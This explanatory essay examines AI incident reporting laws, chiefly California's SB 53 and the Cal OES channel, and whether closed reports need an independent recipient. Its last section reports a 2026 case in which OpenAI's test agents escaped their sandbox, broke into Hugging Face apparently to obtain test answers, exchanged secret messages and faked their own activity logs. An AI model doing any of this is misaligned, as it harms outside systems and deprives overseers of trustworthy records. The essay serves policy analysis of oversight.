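# Who receives AI incident reports: public access and the independence of the receiving office

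## What an AI incident report is and who can read it

An AI incident report is a notice to a public body that an AI system caused or nearly caused a defined kind of harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long relied on such notices, but they are new for AI. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four jurisdictions that had made them compulsory for general-purpose AI (systems, such as large language models, that can be used for many tasks) by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's RAISE Act has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event.

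Governments want these reports because testing a system before its release does not reveal every problem. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that security holes, misuse and ethical failures depend heavily on the setting and may appear only once people are using the system. Somebody then has to tell the government about these problems, and the company usually knows the most about them.

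A government can use the information in an incident report to help everyone avoid a repeat, or to hold the company responsible. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries are designed to do both, because a company that expects a fine has reason to report less. This conflict affects most design choices for a reporting channel, including who receives the report.

### The parts of a reporting channel

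*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists what any reporting system must specify: which events count, what the report contains, who must or may file it, and who gets the information. Laws are easier to compare when divided into these six parts: a duty to report, a reporting threshold (the legal definition of how serious an event must be), a deadline, a receiving office (the public body that the company must report to), that office's powers, and a rule on public access. An invented case shows how these parts fit together.

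Suppose a company sells a water utility an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The company has set up the agent to plan maintenance and propose changes for an engineer to approve. One night it sends commands straight to the pumps. Two pumping stations stop, the company needs five hours to shut the agent out, and part of a town has no water until morning. Nobody is hurt. This is a loss-of-control incident because the system acted outside the limits its developer set and the developer failed to stop it in time.

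A company often learns of an AI incident from a person, for example through a phone call. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In some cases the company may never learn of the harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of one agent passing infectious code or prompts to another, where the business running the first agent does not observe what happens to the second.

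The company's lawyers now check whether the duty covers their firm and whether the event meets the threshold. The EU AI Act covers a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and the town's water came back. California's SB 53 covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. A careful lawyer could argue from this wording that the town's night without water falls outside both provisions. The company alone decides whether its own accident is reportable, and if it decides against reporting, the receiving office may never hear of the event.

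Experience in other industries suggests that companies take advantage of vague or incomplete definitions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how the US road-safety regulator left unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults. They also describe how some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. Where states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

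A very low reporting threshold overwhelms the office with trivial reports. But requiring actual injury excludes near misses, which make up most of what there is to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

If the law in the invented case covers any long interruption of an essential service, the company must report this one, and the deadline starts to run. SB 53 and the EU AI Act allow between 24 hours and 15 days, depending on the harm, which is too short to finish a proper investigation. Sidhu and colleagues therefore propose a chain of reports. The first identifies the system, how the customer was using it, the type and rough extent of the harm, and the suspected cause, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving office gives this report a number, which all later reports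 carry. On the third day, the company might write that two stations stopped for five hours (known), that 9,000 households lost water (estimated), and that it cannot yet explain why the stations stopped. Six weeks later, its final report might trace the fault to a software update that widened the agent's permissions.

The office might then audit the company, order a repair or seek a fine, if the law allows it. It might only pass the report on. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their paper, describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single contact point for many kinds of reports, which sends reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator and reports of ecological damage to the environmental regulator. The office might also do nothing, perhaps for lack of staff. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions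 of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents.

Then a local journalist asks the office for a copy. Whether she gets one depends on the rule on public access.

### Mandatory, voluntary and whistleblower reports

In the invented case, the law required the company that sold the agent to report the event by a set deadline. Mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, and it can supply most of an office's information. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submitted 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration, all of which the law required them to file. But Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that adverse reactions to vaccines are reported at low rates even where the law requires a report.

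A voluntary report comes from someone who is not required to file, such as a user, a hospital, an engineer at the utility, or a company describing a near miss below the reporting threshold. Such reports can fill the gaps that a mandate leaves, but people seldom turn to the government first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

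A whistleblower's report comes from inside the company without its consent. If the company's lawyers decided that an event fell below the reporting threshold, an engineer who disagreed could report it to the authorities herself. The company would not control the wording or timing, and she would risk her job. Her protection depends on which disclosures the law covers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, many existing whistleblower laws focus on violations of law, but an AI company could release a model in violation of its own published safety policy without breaking any statute. They suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well.

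### Databases that draw on the news

Most AI incidents that the public can look up are in databases that volunteers, researchers and international bodies compile from published accounts, rather than from reports made through any of these routes. Companies are not required to contribute to them.

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database. It began at the Partnership on AI, where volunteers and contractors gathered publicly known cases by hand, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). By 13 October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The database's editors use "report" differently, to mean a piece of evidence about an event, often a news article, so one incident can have several reports. Anyone may submit a case, but many come from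 the lead editor, whom eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) credits with 825 submissions. The next largest entry, "Anonymous", has 157.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies on software instead. Its monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

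Anyone can read these collections, and no government office filters what goes into them. But they rely on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues warn that media-based data miss minor events and over-represent famous ones, and that a rising count may mean more harm per use, more use, or more attention. The data also come late. For the 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles that they examined, the average reporting delay was 170 days, while SB 53 and the EU AI Act allow a company 15 days or less. The technical cause is often missing because the company has not disclosed it. In the invented case, a database would probably record that a town lost its water, but it would record the agent's part only if somebody had told a journalist.

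### Open and closed channels

A reporting channel is open if the receiving office publishes the individual reports, in full or with parts removed, and closed if the public cannot obtain them. Publishing only annual totals does not make a channel open, because a reader who knows that an office received fourteen reports still cannot judge how it handled any of them. An office can protect the person who files a report without closing the channel, by removing the name and publishing the rest. Wei and Heim classify systems as open, confidential or anonymous by who learns the reporter's identity, which is a separate question from whether the public can read the reports.

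One reason a legislature might keep incident reports from the public is to protect trade secrets. A useful report explains how the system works and which safeguard failed, and competitors would want that information. Bommasani and colleagues accept confidentiality for this purpose, but their argument limits how far it should extend. Publishing what competitors already know does a company little or no harm, and a company can give the government sensitive material at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

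Another reason for secrecy is that details can help attackers. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. The standard practice in software security is to warn the maker, wait for the repair and then publish. Wei and Heim doubt that this works as well for AI, because developers may not be able to correct a safety failure in a model as readily as they patch a security hole. If no repair arrives, a report that was supposed to stay secret for weeks could stay secret indefinitely. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish general descriptions of a risk, which an office can publish safely, from details of a specific vulnerability, which it should publish only after warning those who can fix it. On that view, security concerns justify cutting passages from a report much more often than withholding all of it.

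The remaining reason is that publicity may discourage reporting. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes this as an incentive problem, since the company that shares an incident bears the embarrassment while everyone who learns from it benefits. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. There is some evidence for the general idea in a survey that Wei and Heim cite, in which 72% of physicians said they would have been more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

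But those physicians could choose whether to report. When the law requires a company to report, a penalty for not reporting can partly replace the promise of secrecy that encourages volunteers. The argument still partly applies, because the company judges whether an incident meets the threshold and chooses how to describe it. Wei and Heim also note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report. Nobody has yet measured well how much candour a mandatory report from an AI company loses when the public can read it.

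Restricting who can read reports also has drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms, partly because governments have limited resources. They therefore generally favour public disclosure, but they accept that incident reports may be kept confidential and suggest that agencies might share anonymised findings with other developers.

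### Four kinds of independence

If the public cannot read a report, it matters more what kind of office can. Independence here means that others do not direct the receiving office, and an office can have one kind of independence but lack the rest.

- Independence from the reporting company. The sign to look for is who pays. An office that lives on fees from the companies it oversees has a reason to keep them content.
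- Independence from the political executive. Here the sign is who appoints the head and who can dismiss them. A head whom a governor can remove at will must reckon with the governor's view of a report that embarrasses a large employer.
- Independence from the punishing authority. It is missing where the office that reads the report also prosecutes or fines the company that wrote it.
- Independence from any duty to promote the industry. It is missing where the same office also has the task of helping AI companies grow.

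An office with the power to punish may receive more guarded reports than a more independent one and still prevent more harm. Wei and Heim find that people trust an office more when it cannot punish them, and that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on their own work. But they also cite a study of laws that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, who do bring cases. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms gave up unsafe practices.

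When incident reports are public, a journalist, a rival developer or a victim's lawyer can read them and object if the receiving office overlooks something. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an office that receives reports through a closed channel has studied, misunderstood or ignored them. This is the basis for the claim that a closed channel is only as valuable as its recipient is independent. Supporters of publication think it unwise to rely on any single reader. Others would leave the reports with an executive office under an elected governor or president, whom voters can remove, and would ask to whom a fully independent office answers. The recipient's independence may also matter less than the claim suggests, since a legislature may be able to demand the file, another agency may hold a copy, or an engineer at the company may disclose what happened.

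## California: reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, created a closed channel for reporting AI incidents to the governor's own administration. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest AI models must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters. Until a week before the Assembly passed it, the bill named the attorney general as the recipient.

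### Who must report

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

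A company that sells a product built on another company's model has no duty to report. If the firm behind the water utility's agent had rented its model from a frontier developer, the developer, not the firm, would have to report a qualifying event. The developer would have to report only after discovering the event, and it might know very little about how its customer's agent ran a town's pumps. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked legislators to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, but the enacted law contains no such exemption.

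Members of the public may also report incidents to Cal OES. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold, but does not require it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm.

- **Stolen or altered weights.** A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a complete frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category until somebody was hurt as a result.
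- **Catastrophic harm.** This category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. An AI cyberattack that cost $200 million and hurt nobody would apparently fall short.
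- **Loss of control.** The developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a company has to decide for itself whether an agent that exceeded its permissions for five hours was out of control.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No one needs to have been harmed.

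The deception category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers test whether a model will deceive them, and without the exclusion they might have to report deception they had deliberately elicited. But if a model deceived its developer during a test of something else, such as programming skill, the event could still qualify.

These definitions leave out many events safety researchers would want to know about. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

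### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. The appropriate authority depends on the incident and need not be Cal OES.

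Legislative staff explained the choice in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. If a developer found that its model had helped to make a biological weapon, they wrote, law enforcement could respond faster and more effectively than Cal OES. Staff understood that the developer would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES. The statute is less clear, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, and a lawyer might argue that the urgent notice replaces the later report. The staff's reading makes more sense, since otherwise the most dangerous incidents could be missing from Cal OES's files.

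The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to state the cause, count the people affected or describe a repair. The report resembles the first notice in the series of reports that Sidhu and colleagues propose, but California does not require the later ones. A developer that learns more may amend its report. Business groups had complained that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. The short form largely meets that complaint, but it also means Cal OES may never learn why the incident happened.

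Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. SB 53 gives it no power to question the company, demand its records, inspect its systems or order a repair.

A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, depending on severity. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

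This arrangement makes a missing report hard to detect. The attorney general can punish a company for failing to report an incident, but the reports go to Cal OES, which has no duty to forward them. Even if the attorney general received every report, they would have to learn of an unreported incident from another source, such as a news story or an employee.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

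Cal OES also receives confidential summaries of the risks from large frontier developers' internal use of their own models. A company might, for example, use a new model to write code for months before releasing the model. If the company assesses whether such use could lead to a catastrophe, it must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Because the summaries cover potential harm, a company may have to send one even when no incident has occurred. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

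The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. Business groups objected to the quarterly schedule even after the summaries became confidential, and warned that Cal OES would need strong protection against criminals and foreign adversaries. The security warning is reasonable, because an office that collects descriptions of several leading AI companies' weaknesses becomes an attractive target.

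### Protected reports from employees

Employees can report without going through Cal OES. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting.

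An engineer who disagrees with her company's lawyers about whether an event is reportable can take her evidence to the attorney general, including through an existing telephone hotline, because failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53. During the first review of a call, the attorney general must keep her identity and her employer's confidential. If the company later dismisses her, she must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

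The law also partly closes the gap in whistleblower protection that Bommasani and colleagues identified. Large frontier developers must now publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaching the framework is a violation that an employee can report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general protection for people who report violations of law. The July version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them in September. Committee staff noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) without SB 53's protection.

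Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise such concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the disclosures with its directors and officers, except any whom the employee accuses.

An employee's account is one of the few checks on a company's decision not to report an incident. But the attorney general may have the employee's account while Cal OES has the company's reports. Each office is allowed, but not required, to share reports with other state agencies.

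### Who can read the reports

The California Public Records Act lets people request documents from state agencies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and covered employees' reports from that act. A journalist who asked for the report on a town's water failure would therefore have no right to it. SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing its own account.

The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify exempting these reports from public disclosure. The Legislature found that they may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not cite trade secrets or argue that companies report more candidly in private. The exemption seems broader than this reason supports, because SB 53 exempts whole reports, not only their dangerous details, and sets no end date. A defender could reply that an emergency office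 may not know which technical details are dangerous, and cannot take them back once they are released.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. SB 53 does not entitle these recipients to a copy. The attorney general's office could presumably receive one as an appropriate state agency. SB 53 does not prevent the office from using a company's report in a case against that company, nor does it promise leniency in exchange for candour.

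From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The attorney general must produce a similar report on employees' disclosures. CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, observed that the public will not learn which models were involved. Few companies can afford to train models of this size, so there may be very little to aggregate. If Cal OES received two reports in a year, it could hardly describe them in useful detail without revealing which companies they concerned.

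### When a federal report can replace the state one

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. To do so, Cal OES adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting rules as long as it does so, and violates California law if it doesn't.

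The federal rule does not have to require reports to California. A developer could therefore send its incident reports only to a federal agency, and Cal OES might never see them. Federal law would then determine who could read them. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, but those conditions concern reporting standards and the rule's purpose, and do not require the federal recipient to be independent in any way.

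Committee staff thought the clause might help establish a national reporting system, which would spare companies from reporting the same event to many governments. The clause would also let Cal OES change who receives California's reports by regulation, without a new vote in the Legislature.

### How the emergency office replaced the attorney general

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on that report for SB 53.

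Under the new bill as it stood in July 2025, the attorney general would have received and reviewed incident reports, updated the definition of a covered developer and sued violators, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. A later Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, still describes a mechanism that the attorney general would administer.

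Amendments dated 5 September changed the recipient of incident reports from the attorney general to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The change came so late that the same document still includes a statement from Wiener's office and a letter from the bill's supporters that describe reports going to the attorney general.

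| | Bill before the July hearing | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Reportable outside such a test if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
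| Number of people killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to Cal OES |

For the hypothetical water failure, the narrower threshold matters more than the new recipient. The July wording might have required a report because the loss of control cost the utility money. The enacted wording would not have required one, even if reports still went to the attorney general.

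The governor's administration helped negotiate the September amendments. At the 11 September hearing, which appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described the final amendments as the result of negotiations with the administration and others. Neither said who had asked to change the recipient of incident reports, and nobody at the hearing gave a reason for the change. Committee staff listed thirteen changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, but this change was not on the list.

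Cost may explain the move. The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight more staff at about $2 million a year and said it could not absorb the cost. Cal OES already ran the state's cybersecurity centre. The negotiators may instead have wanted to separate the office that reads reports from the office that sues. The September amendments also took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, so the move may have been part of a wider effort to limit the attorney general's role. No one involved confirmed any of these explanations in the committee analysis or at the hearing.

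Changing the recipient from the attorney general to Cal OES gave up independence from the governor in return for independence from enforcement. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the attorney general would have been largely free of the governor's direction, but would also have been the authority that punishes companies. Cal OES cannot sue anyone, but it is part of the governor's administration. A company that fears prosecution therefore has somewhat less reason to be guarded with Cal OES, and one with influence over the governor has more reason to be pleased with the change. The change also suits people who want an accountable executive to hold the reports.

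### The office that reads the reports

SB 53 does nothing to protect Cal OES from political direction. It sets no term for the director and no limits on dismissal, and it leaves the appointment to existing law. That the office is part of the governor's administration suggests that the director depends on the governor's confidence. Under a provision in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code*, Cal OES already analyses threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including possible mass-casualty events, and gives the results to the governor.

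Cal OES is more independent of the companies. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that most of its money comes from the federal government and the state's General Fund, so it does not depend on fees from AI developers. SB 53 also does not task it with promoting the industry. The governor, however, aims both to promote the industry and to protect the public. When the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an AI programme for cyber defence in August, it described the state as committed to fostering innovation while protecting public safety.

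Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and the public to report through a secure portal on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes the centre as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. The centre's staff should be well placed to understand the theft of model weights or an AI cyberattack. It is less clear that they could judge whether a model had deceived its developer, or whether its advice on making a pathogen was expert-level.

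It is unclear how many people at Cal OES read AI reports. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed 1,914 positions for the whole office, including about 641 for grants and disaster funding. The Senate's floor analysis estimated SB 53's costs for the Department of Justice, the courts and several other bodies, but gave no figure for Cal OES. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the Department of Justice requested $4.3 million to carry out new mandates, citing its oversight and enforcement duties under SB 53. Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies that carry it out.

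Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who previously worked on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study published through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Another author has moved to Anthropic. People who helped write the study's advice therefore now work at both the office that receives incident reports and a company that must file them.

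Singer and colleagues write that several early choices will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One is how to triage incident information, which means sorting what an office receives and deciding what to handle first. They also argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Receiving more information would make triage harder, because there would be more reports to sort.

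SB 53 lets Cal OES ignore reports from the public, even though a member of the public may be the only person to report an incident that a company has decided is not reportable. If Cal OES gives those reports the lowest priority, it relies even more on companies' judgment about what to report. The law also leaves Cal OES to decide which reports to send on and to whom, and outsiders cannot check those decisions.

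The Legislature has had trouble with Cal OES's reporting before, on a new emergency telephone system. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019, and Cal OES paused it in late 2024 after technical failures. In March 2026 the Senate committee's staff wrote that the office's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant challenges. This is a reason for caution about relying on the office's own summaries, though it does not show that Cal OES would mishandle an AI incident. Legislators had other sources on the telephone system, because dispatch centres experienced the lost calls themselves and news outlets reported on them. For AI incidents they may have only an anonymised annual report. Cal OES's reporting page does not give the number of reports it has received, so that figure may not be available until the first annual report in 2027.

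## The Hugging Face attack: what California's emergency office and attorney general each did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The attorney general investigated OpenAI under other laws and sued it on 16 November 2026. In September 2025, legislators had replaced the attorney general as the recipient of incident reports.

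### How the attack became known

OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had not told them to attack a real company.

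Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking skill. Hugging Face reported no effect on its customers' other models and datasets.

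Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, in a blog post on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. On 20 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which another unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

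KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI published its full investigation on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an outside report in late August. According to Mission Local's summary of that report, around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, 700 of them joined the attack, and agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

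OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would probably have started with what OpenAI knew in May and what it did about it, which their report could not cover.

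### Why the state said the attack fell below the threshold

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division of Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, which quoted him, did not give his reasoning. Politico also concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

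The likely reasoning appears in a July legal analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which compared the attack with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident. It ruled out the three that require actual harm because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited.

That left the category for models that deceive their developer. One of its conditions is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered it uncertain whether this condition was met, partly because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings make the condition easier to satisfy, because agents that fake their own logs are interfering with the records a developer would use to monitor them.

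The deception must also occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception, and Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law calls catastrophic. But SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents appear to have done both. The condition also concerns what the event shows about future risk, so the attack could meet it despite the small loss at Hugging Face.

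Snow's answer was therefore a reasonable reading of SB 53, but not the only possible one. He also gave it 16 days before OpenAI published its investigation. In September, when the evidence about the logs was public, a Cal OES spokesperson said only that SB 53 does not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is not publicly known whether the office had looked at the deception category again.

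The attack fits the purpose of the law better than its definition. The Legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that timely reports would help the government respond if advanced and possibly threatening capabilities emerged in frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The July 2025 version of the bill, which had lower thresholds, would probably have covered the attack.

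Senator Wiener's assessment of SB 53 changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### Whether OpenAI filed a report

There is no public evidence that OpenAI sent Cal OES an incident report. KQED reported that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not name Cal OES. OpenAI may have filed a report voluntarily, and it may also have described the risk in one of its confidential summaries on the internal use of its models. SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from public records requests, so a journalist could not find out by requesting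 them.

Legislators did not seem to know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for reporting when it passed. If Cal OES has received no reports, that could be because no qualifying event has occurred or because companies are ignoring the law.

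Cal OES might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about such an attack, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents. SB 53's short form requires none of these details, and the office cannot demand them.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

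Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI over the attack in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. He told a conference that month that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In October his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

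Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims, neither of which is for failing to report an incident under SB 53.

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
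- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The court may have to decide how far this idea extends to harm that has not yet happened.

No court has tested these allegations. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI disclosed to his office more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public about a third of the incidents.

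The larger figure, 80, is OpenAI's own count of losses of control. These could be much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, so the figure does not show that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Bonta has not been able to describe most of these events. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI withheld detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

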